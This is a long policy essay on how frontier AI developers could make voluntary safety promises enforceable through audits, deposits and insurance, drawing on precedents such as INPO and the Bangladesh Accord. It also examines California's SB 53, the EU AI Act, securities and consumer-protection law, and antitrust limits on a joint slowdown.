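> Members pay two years of inspection costs in advance, in proportion to their revenue, into a fund that an independent panel controls. No member pays an auditor directly. The panel assigns each member a lead auditor by lot, for two years, from a list of qualified organizations. The people leading an audit may not own shares in any member, and the member may not dismiss the auditor. The auditor's team is based at the member's offices and may examine every model, including those in training or internal use, and all records of tests, incidents and computing power. Each quarter, the auditor reports whether the member has kept each promise. A major release or a serious incident triggers an extra check. The panel also draws two members by lot each quarter, and a different auditor repeats part of each member's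 check without warning. Auditors earn a bonus if the repeat check confirms their test results. Within 30 days of each check, the panel publishes whether the member kept each promise, broke it, or left too little evidence to tell. The member has ten days to correct factual errors and may publish a reply. The panel withholds only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If a member refuses access without good reason, the panel publishes the refusal and treats the promise being checked as broken.

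The repeat checks cover a third of all audits, rather than a fifth as with readings in Gujarat, because each auditor would have so few clients. An auditor that falsified four quarterly reports in a row would have about an 80% chance of facing at least one repeat check, compared with 59% if the checks covered a fifth of audits.

The two-year term is a compromise. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor may need more than a year to learn about a complicated client, but Short and colleagues found that returning auditors report fewer problems. The panel could replace three of the six auditors each year so that it never has to train six new teams at once.

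If a permanent team costs $4 million a year and a repeat check costs $500,000, the whole plan would cost $28 million a year, or a little under $5 million per member on average. These are rough guesses, but frontier developers could probably afford several times as much. Enough qualified people will probably be harder to find than the money, so the panel might begin with the promises that need the least inside access and add the others as it recruits more teams.

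A member could also keep poor records to avoid an unfavourable finding. The panel should therefore tell members in advance what records each promise requires, and treat two consecutive quarters of inadequate evidence as a breach.

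## Making a breach costly without a regulator

By the time a panel finds that a member has broken its promise, the member may have earned more from the breach than the finding will cost it. A company that is thinking of cheating doesn't know whether anyone will notice, so it has to weigh the penalty by the chance of paying it. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

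Suppose a developer would gain $60 million by skipping its tests, and the auditor has a 30% chance of noticing. To deter this, the penalty has to be more than $200 million, because 30% of $200 million is $60 million. If better monitoring raises the chance to 60%, any penalty above $100 million is enough.

The penalty includes any payment the company makes and anything else it loses, such as customers and staff. Detection deters a breach only if a penalty follows, and members of voluntary codes have often preferred to forgive one another. If the auditor finds 60% of breaches and the members punish only half of those, the chance of a penalty falls back to 30% and the penalty has to be $200 million again.

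The fine needed to deter a breach also depends on how quickly the breach is discovered. In the hardest case of the repeated game described earlier, the threat of an open race could not deter a developer that earned 10 a quarter by complying and 30 by cheating. If the others were sure to discover the breach after one quarter, adding a fine of 6.4 would deter it. If they took two quarters, the fine would have to be 45, because the developer would profit from a second quarter of cheating and would care less about a fine that was further away.

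### Publicity and expulsion

The easiest penalty to impose is to publish the breach and let customers, investors and employees react. Publicity can be powerful after a disaster. When a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, people found the labels of Western brands in the rubble, and a petition aimed at the brands collected 900,000 signatures in less than a month. A broken promise that hasn't yet hurt anyone gets much less attention. Mistral and Zhipu, for example, still had no safety framework more than a year after missing the Seoul deadline.

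Members may also be reluctant to expose one another, because they share a reputation and the news could hurt them all.

An expelled company loses the benefits of membership. That hurts a supplier that depends on the members for orders, as it did nine chemical distributors. It would hurt an AI developer much less, since customers who want its model can still buy it. Expulsion would also end the auditor's access, so the other members would lose information about the company they had most reason to worry about. They could make membership more valuable by sharing test methods and research only with members. Withholding warnings about security threats would be a worse idea, because the public would suffer too if the expelled company were hacked.

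### Grading companies in front of their peers

The American nuclear industry found a way to embarrass companies without publicity. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

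The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate. Electricity can come from other sources, so another accident might have led the public to demand the closure of every nuclear plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO then changed the industry.

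The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and described INPO's methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, where they might watch operators handle a simulated emergency, and another week or two on the report. They did not use a checklist, because INPO wanted to discourage plants from merely ticking boxes.

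INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, most of the others got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Each year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. One of them told Rees that seeing the list "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs". An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the sites with a 1. The executive Rees interviewed called the system "management by embarrassment", and thought it worked because people who have risen to run a large company can't bear to look bad in front of their peers.

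INPO kept its inspection results from the public, which seems to have made its inspectors more honest. At first it sent its reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found that the inspectors were "pulling their punches" because executives worried about what might happen if blunt criticism got out. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, a change its chief executive credited with making discussions more candid (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*).

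Alongside its public findings, the panel in an AI code could give private grades of this kind, shown only to the members' chief executives and boards. But embarrassment may work less well on AI executives, who compete directly and may not care what their rivals think of them. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so an executive could admit to a problem without losing customers to the other companies.

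### Insurance

INPO's grades also affected what a company paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear companies, covers damage to their plants and losses from interruptions. It looked at INPO's grades at least once a year and charged lower premiums to sites with good ones. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed ending its cover. No company had tried leaving. Finding another insurer would be difficult, since this one covers essentially all American nuclear plant property (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024).

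AI developers could copy this by founding a mutual insurer and requiring every member to buy cover from it. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a financial reason to insist on good inspections. Raising a member's premium is also easier than expelling the member, because the insurer can make a small increase for a small fault.

But the nuclear insurer mainly covers the plant owner's own losses. An AI insurer would have to cover harm to strangers, and it would pay only when the developer was legally liable. If courts seldom held developers responsible for what criminals did with their models, insurance would give developers little reason to prevent such misuse. A disaster could also cost more than the insurer and all its members could pay, and the insurer would have few past claims to help it set premiums.

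### What INPO achieved

American reactors' output rose from less than half of their maximum in the early 1970s to about 91% in 2010, and the country has had no major reactor accident since Three Mile Island. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), whom Taylor and Wolak cite, found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after the accident than before it, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. This is consistent with INPO's grades embarrassing the worst performers, but government inspectors were probably also paying the most attention to those plants.

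Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit but list other causes. Government regulation changed after the accident. The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, which let the better operators run more plants. Some states began to reward companies for keeping their reactors running. These changes overlapped, and researchers can't compare members with nonmembers, as they did in the chemical industry, because every company with a plant belonged to INPO.

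The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded organization can be impartial.

### The regulator behind INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is often the leading example of successful self-regulation, but it is a doubtful example of a code without outside enforcement. INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

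INPO's most famous success depended on this. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Years of private pressure had failed until the government closed the plant, and the company then needed the government's permission to reopen it, though Taylor and Wolak treat the case as proof that INPO could hold a company to its recommendations.

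Nuclear companies also had less to gain from carelessness than AI developers do. Regulators set their prices, so a company that took a risk to produce more electricity could not earn a huge profit from it. Taylor and Wolak warn that this changed as plants began to sell in open markets. In Texas in the summer of 2011, a megawatt-hour that cost a nuclear plant about $15 to produce could sell for as much as $3,000, which gave owners a reason to postpone repairs.

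The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it. It cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The nuclear industry may soon provide a better test of how well INPO works with less help from the regulator. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) reported that the NRC planned to inspect plants less often, and that its chairman defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. It also reported that of the nine new reactor companies in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics,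 said it was too early to commit fully before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

### A contract that unions could enforce

Clothing brands took a different approach in Bangladesh. On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in the columns of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. An official ordered the building to close, but factory managers made their workers come in the next day, when it collapsed, killing at least 1,134 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) notes that auditors had visited two of the factories shortly before the collapse.

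Before the collapse, campaigners had been asking brands to sign a binding agreement on factory safety. Gap had taken part in the talks but decided in October 2012 to rely on its own programme, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. After the collapse, two international union federations and the first brands agreed on a contract in less than three weeks, and about 220 companies eventually signed it. The signature of H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, encouraged others to follow.

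The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years and contained these terms:

- The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.
- A committee with three union members, three company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization appointed an independent safety inspector. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports.
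- The inspector published a report on each factory within six weeks, with a plan for repairs.
- Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs by a deadline and ensure that they could afford to do so. It had to stop buying from any factory that persistently refused.
- If a union or a brand thought a signatory had broken the contract, the committee ruled within 21 days. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, in which private judges decide the case, and a court in the losing company's home country could enforce the ruling.

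The factories therefore faced a penalty from their buyers, and the buyers faced one from the unions. By April 2018, inspectors had covered 1,620 factories, made more than 25,000 follow-up visits and found about 134,000 hazards, according to *The Bangladesh Accord* (Dunning, 2018). The factories had corrected 84% of these hazards or were waiting for an inspector to confirm that they had.

The unions used the arbitration clause twice. In July and October 2016 they brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to ensure that the suppliers could pay for the repairs. The three arbitrators, one of whom was Dunning, decided in September 2017 that they had the power to hear the cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018,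 before the arbitrators ruled on whether either had broken the contract.

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports workers. By July 2018 both brands had met their terms, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). IndustriALL, one of the two union federations, sees this as proof that the contract could hold companies to account.

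The settlements show that a private contract can make a multinational company pay for neglecting a safety promise. But they were probably a weak deterrent. The $2 million was at most about $13,000 per factory, and most of it went towards repairs that the brand should already have made sure its suppliers could afford. If a company that breaks a promise pays only what keeping it would have cost, breaking the promise is profitable whenever there is some chance of not having to pay. The brand also had to pay lawyers, but the arbitrators kept its name secret, so it avoided much of the bad publicity.

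### The brands' rival alliance

Most large American brands refused to sign. Dunning explains that they feared class actions in American courts and liability for disasters at their suppliers as well as for breaking the contract. Many of them, including Gap and Walmart, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Brands, mostly European, and unions | Brands, mostly North American |
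| How members could settle a dispute | A committee, then binding arbitration | No arbitration |
| Public information on progress | The status of each repair at each factory | One overall rating for each factory |
| Repairs reported | 84% by April 2018, including those awaiting confirmation | 93% by the end of 2018 |

The Alliance's figure comes from its last report, which Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* summarizes. The Alliance also cut off 178 factories for making too little progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). The raw totals are therefore no evidence that the binding code achieved more. They don't show that it achieved less either, since the two figures come from different dates and different sets of factories, and the Clean Clothes Campaign later put the Accord's figure at 89%.

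Publishing information made more difference to what outsiders could learn. In *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (2016), the International Labor Rights Forum, the Clean Clothes Campaign and two other groups examined 175 factories that supplied brands in both schemes. They used the Accord's records because the Alliance did not publish the status of individual repairs. They found that 62% of the factories lacked proper fire exits and 47% had major structural problems after the repair deadlines had passed, usually by more than a year. The Alliance still rated many of these factories "On Track". Its director told the groups that this rating meant a factory would be substantially safe by 2018, when the Alliance was due to end.

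The Alliance replied that the groups had used inaccurate and outdated information. The groups were not neutral, because they had helped to bring about the Accord and signed it as witnesses. Their findings also count against the Accord, since brands bound by it were buying from the same unsafe factories. The Accord did not prevent the delays, but it made them visible and gave the unions grounds to sue.

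Donaghey and Reinecke conclude that a company-run programme can solve problems well in the short run, but that improvements last only if workers are involved. The Accord had trouble lasting too. By June 2018 about 176 of the 220 companies had signed its successor, so roughly a fifth had left, at least for the moment, once they were free to.

### Buyers, deposits and staff

In Bangladesh, the brands had power over the factories because the factories needed their orders. Oil companies once had similar power over tanker owners. After the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 119,000 tonnes of oil off south-west England in 1967, the owners set up a voluntary scheme to compensate governments for cleaning up spills, and every member had to carry insurance for this. Companies that hired tankers added a contract clause guaranteeing the owner's membership. Dunning reports that the scheme covered half of the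 world's tanker capacity in 1969 and 99% by 1972. It ended in 1997, when international treaties had taken over.

A large customer could ask an AI developer for a similar guarantee. If the panel found a breach, the customer could cancel its contract and get some of its money back. Each customer can do this without waiting for the rest of the industry. As in timber, though, buyers insist on a promise only if they can get what they need elsewhere. Some of the largest cloud companies also own shares in AI developers, so they would lose money by punishing those developers.

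A deposit doesn't depend on anyone else's willingness to act. Each member could place $200 million with an independent trustee, who would pay the member interest and keep some or all of the deposit if the member broke a promise. If a breach had a 60% chance of being detected, the threat of losing the whole deposit would deter breaches worth up to $120 million to the member. The other members would not have to sue for the money, and the member at fault could not avoid paying by running short of cash. The trustee should give any forfeited money to a cause that no member controls, because rivals that stood to receive it would have a reason to make false accusations. American courts may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the harm, so members should record how they chose the amount.

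Staff can make every penalty more effective, because they often know about a breach before an auditor does. If their reports raised the chance of detection from 30% to 60%, members could halve the penalty without lowering its expected value. But people who fear for their jobs tend to keep quiet. In a survey that the drilling contractor Transocean commissioned weeks before the Deepwater Horizon accident, 46% of the crew members questioned thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. The Bangladesh Accord required a confidential channel for workers' complaints and protected the pay of those who refused to enter a dangerous building.

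AI developers could promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against employees who report a suspected breach to the panel, and not to take away their shares. The panel could also reward these employees from the forfeited deposit, but only after confirming the breach, since paying sooner might attract false reports. Employees can penalize a developer themselves by resigning, because developers compete fiercely for the best researchers. But employees who expect to become rich if the company wins may not want to slow it down.

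### Who could bring a claim

Developers could write most of these penalties into a contract now, without a new law, though antitrust law limits what rivals may impose together. They could sign over deposits, protect employees who report breaches, give customers the right to cancel, and agree to arbitration. A mutual insurer would take longer to set up.

The contract also needs someone willing to enforce it. Rival developers would have the strongest interest in stopping a breach, but a company that sues may fear being sued later. The Bangladesh Accord worked partly because the unions did not buy or sell clothes and had little to lose by bringing a case. Even they relied on a law firm that represented them for free.

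No union represents the people a dangerous AI model might harm, so the members could sign the contract with an independent nonprofit and fund its legal costs in advance. Customers could also bring claims under their own contracts, but probably only for their own losses.

Arbitrators can rule only on promises that are definite enough. They could easily decide whether a company published a report within 30 days, or whether it released a model that had failed an outside test. They would struggle with a promise to take "appropriate" precautions, and the company would probably win.

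They may also be slow. The Bangladesh cases took about a year and a half to settle, which would be far too long for AI developers if their contest might end at any time. The contract should therefore make the panel's ruling take effect at once, even if the company appeals. The terms might read:

> Each member makes these promises to the other members and to an independent foundation. The foundation, any member or any member's employee may report a suspected breach to the panel, which will rule within 21 days. If the panel finds a breach, the member must stop the conduct at once, and the trustee will take from its deposit the amount listed for that promise. The member may appeal to binding arbitration but must obey the ruling in the meantime. The member must refill its deposit within 30 days. A member may leave the code after giving 12 months' notice, and its promises and deposit remain in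 force until the notice period ends.

### When a company is far ahead

Without the notice period, a company could escape every penalty by quitting. Notice would also warn the other companies in time to respond. But a company with a large enough lead may decide to break the contract openly and pay the penalty.

If a company expected to gain $20 billion by breaching the code, forfeiting a $200 million deposit would take away only 1% of the gain. Members could instead deposit their own shares, so that the penalty would grow with the company's success. Suppose a breach would raise a company's value by 10%. If detection were certain, the owners would have to forfeit just over 9% of the company to wipe out the gain. With a 60% chance of detection, they would have to forfeit about 15%. Some boards might accept that in return for similar promises from their rivals.

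To deter a breach that would double the company's value, the owners would have to forfeit half of the doubled value if detection were certain, and 83% if the chance of detection were 60%. A board seems very unlikely to agree to this. Private penalties of a realistic size can therefore deter a company from skipping a test or hiding a report, but probably not from a breach that it expects to bring a decisive lead.

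Such a company would still need staff and enormous computing power. Its cloud and chip suppliers could quickly stop its work if their contracts let them cut it off after a breach. This may be the only private penalty strong enough to stop a company that far ahead. But a supplier would lose one of its best customers, and if several suppliers agreed to cut the company off together, a court might treat that as an illegal boycott.

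## Using the law as a backstop and staying within antitrust rules

Private penalties are probably too small to deter a developer that expects a decisive lead. A government can do more by imposing large fines, ordering a company to withdraw a model or passing a stricter law. But antitrust law limits what rival companies may promise one another, and a joint pause is one of the legally riskiest promises they could make.

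### The threat of regulation

Companies often adopt a code because they expect a law if they do nothing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which the public can win a law only by paying to organize a campaign. Companies can avoid the law by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign no longer seems worthwhile.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 20, for a net gain of 30. If companies adopt a code worth 35, the law would add only 15, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. The public is better off by 5, and the companies avoid the stricter rules. A code can therefore help both, even if companies adopted it only to keep regulators away.

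But the code has to deliver what it promises. If the public believes it is getting 35 when it is getting only 10, there is still no campaign, and the public ends up 20 worse off than with the law. King saw this danger in codes that win "undue credence" from regulators.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, but members may also have put pressure on companies directly, as neighbours or customers, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole difference.

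The threat of regulation has to last as long as the code does. In September 2026, several Democratic leaders wanted sweeping rules for AI, but President Trump said strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A developer that believed Trump had little reason to follow a code just to avoid a federal law.

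### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The government reduced penalties for companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of the plants that committed to police themselves actually did so.

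Plants were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a company's own wish to behave well, but can't replace enforcement.

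The plants chose whether to make the commitment, so the study can't fully separate the effect of inspections from differences between the companies. Still, it suggests that officials should inspect every developer regularly rather than threaten one until it signs, and that careless developers will need the closest supervision after they join.

### California's penalty for breaking a published framework

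California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a developer's safety framework into a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei notes that companies below the revenue threshold are exempt.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework and protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

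The fine is small compared with the possible gains. With a 60% chance of detection, a $1 million penalty deters only breaches worth less than $600,000, unless a court counts one episode as many violations. The law probably deters more by creating official records and the risk of an embarrassing investigation.

SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any major change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a developer that secretly breaks its promise, but not one that openly drops it.

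An early dispute over SB 53 centered on the wording of a developer's promise. In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities "high", and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. A prosecutor would have to establish what the promise meant before proving that OpenAI broke it.

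The federal government may also override the law (pre-emption). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what his administration considers a patchwork of state AI laws, and told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) supported the order but urged Congress to make a national policy permanent. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a single national policy, which also needs legislation. The Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) welcomed the framework.

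Developers therefore shouldn't design a joint code that relies on SB 53 alone. If Congress replaces the state laws with a weaker rule, the signatories' promises could lose their legal force even if no company changes them. Congress could instead apply California's method nationwide.

### The law behind the European code

The European Union's code has much stronger legal backing, because the AI Act behind it sets the legal duties. Breaking the code is not automatically illegal, since a developer may be able to prove in another way that it complied with the Act. But the developer loses its easiest proof of compliance, and the European Commission considers promises made in the code when it sets a fine.

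The duties for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with revenue of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of €900 million. If breaches had a 60% chance of detection and detection always led to the maximum fine, that would deter breaches worth up to €540 million. The developer could lose even more if the Commission withdrew its model from Europe. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

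The Act also binds companies that leave the code, so a developer can escape the Act's duties only if it stops selling in Europe. A purely private contract with a 12-month notice period is much easier to leave.

### Promises to customers and investors

American law also lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against companies that deceive consumers. A broken promise can count as deception if it was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices.

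Facebook's privacy case shows how slowly penalties can build up. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that controlled its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The fine came only after a second breach, eight years after the settlement, which would be far too slow to protect a code in a short AI race.

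AI safety promises are also harder to fit into this law. Customers clearly care whether a developer protects their data, but the FTC might struggle to show that people chose a chatbot because its developer promised to keep strangers from using it to make weapons. In 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, complained to the FTC that GPT-4 was deceptive and a risk to public safety. That complaint concerned a product rather than a joint code, so it didn't test whether the FTC could enforce such a code. State attorneys general have similar powers and could act if the FTC did not.

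Investors can sue listed companies for materially false statements that cost them money. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders accused the company of misleading them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders also sued when its chief executive resigned after breaking the company's ethics rules. They lost in 2017, when a federal appeals court covering California decided that the rules were aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would follow them.

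Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are already publicly traded. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay that questions whether the industry should police itself, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who buy shares in such a sale can generally recover losses from false statements in the offering document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer should therefore describe its safety promises especially carefully in that document.

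Securities law protects investors, though, and they may profit from a breach that endangers the public. If a developer skips its tests, wins customers and causes no accident, its shares rise and investors have no loss to recover. The threat of a lawsuit works best against breaches that are likely to hurt the company when they become known.

### Why companies may promise less

If a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a promise, its lawyers may advise it not to make one. Nike faced this problem after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under California law over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's highest court allowed the case to continue. Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report and didn't publish another until 2005, two years after settling. The lawsuit may have discouraged false statements, but it also left the public with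 less information for a while.

AI developers can respond more subtly by keeping their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. The state could then enforce the framework, while Anthropic could set out broader ambitions in the voluntary policy. Whether California could still penalize a misleading statement about the voluntary policy would depend on what the company said.

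Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks can also favour careless ones. A developer that promises 20 difficult safeguards has 20 ways to break the law, while a rival that promises to "consider appropriate measures" has almost none. A law can reduce this problem by requiring every framework to make certain minimum promises. It can also excuse honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for reasonable statements made in good faith.

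Some loss of ambition may be worth accepting. If pledges would become enforceable, the ones developers drop may be those they didn't expect to keep, and rivals can rely more on the rest. But legislators shouldn't count the remaining pledges as progress if they only describe what companies were already doing.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Suppose three developers could each release a better model in January, but they agree to wait until July. Their subscribers pay the same price for a worse product for six months. The companies may sincerely want more time for safety tests, but the delay also saves them money and protects them from being overtaken. To an outsider, their agreement may look much like a cartel in which factories agree to produce less.

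American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output without asking whether the agreement did any good. They examine most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies usually prefer this test because they can try to show that their cooperation led to better products or let them do something none could do alone.

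It is unclear which of these categories a joint pause would fall into, because no court has ruled on one among AI developers. The companies involved would argue that safety testing improves the product. But courts look for benefits to competition, and they have been reluctant to accept that people are safer when companies compete less.

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that if engineers competed on price, they would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not excuse a restraint on competition by arguing that competition was dangerous.

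That is uncomfortably close to the argument that commercial pressure pushes AI developers into a "race to the bottom". But the engineers' rule restricted bidding without checking whether any bridge was safe. A code that keeps a model off the market because it failed a specific test is easier to defend than one that delays every model on the grounds that racing makes companies careless.

Courts also have reason to be suspicious of joint standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million over their talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies were free to work together on the technology, but they had also agreed not to clean the exhaust better than the law required. A joint AI standard could have the same defect if it discouraged members from taking more care than it required.

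If an illegal pause cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, their losses would be $600 million. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, which would be $1.8 billion. They could seek the whole amount from any one developer that joined the pause. A developer might therefore risk far more by joining a pause than by breaking its own framework under SB 53.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

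On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani reports that they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI company employees about the pressure not to slow down alone. They object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with a private agreement, but not to a company deciding for itself to slow down or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

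The plaintiffs will have to show more than similar opinions. In 2007 the Supreme Court held, in a case about telephone companies, that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to suggest a conspiracy. Amodei's rivals could have supported the idea of a slowdown without committing themselves to one. The plaintiffs may point to OpenAI's later statement that it was working on safety with its top competitors (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay model releases.

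The subscribers also have to show that an agreement harmed them. This may be difficult if, when they sued, no company had yet slowed down because of the agreement. A formal joint pause with a start date and an auditor would make harm much easier for future plaintiffs to show.

A company can face antitrust action for offering to coordinate with a rival, even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which prints advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal the terms on which the company would stop a price war. The FTC did not claim that the rival had agreed.

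Conditional promises can raise antitrust concerns, because a developer's promise to pause if its rivals verifiably pause resembles an offer. In June 2026 Felstead warned in Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

### Waivers, exemptions and guidance

Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Both could be right. Companies can probably share ways to test models without special permission, but they would take a large risk by agreeing to delay models.

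A government agency can promise not to sue companies, but only Congress can fully protect them from private antitrust claims, such as those brought by subscribers. Some senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

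The administration was suspicious too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration also called the companies' request for a broad exemption, which would allow a coordinated slowdown, "moat-digging", meaning protecting a business from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the industry's request a ruse, but it proposes a way to structure safety talks.

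Amodei answers the charge in the post archived by The Code, saying Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The revenue threshold in SB 53 supports this to some extent. But a rule that spares small companies can still protect the leaders from competition with one another, as a joint slowdown would. The companies' motives matter less here than whether an exemption would let them restrict competition beyond what safety requires.

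The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't give the number of respondents, so the survey is more useful for learning the experts' arguments than for judging how widely the profession shares them.

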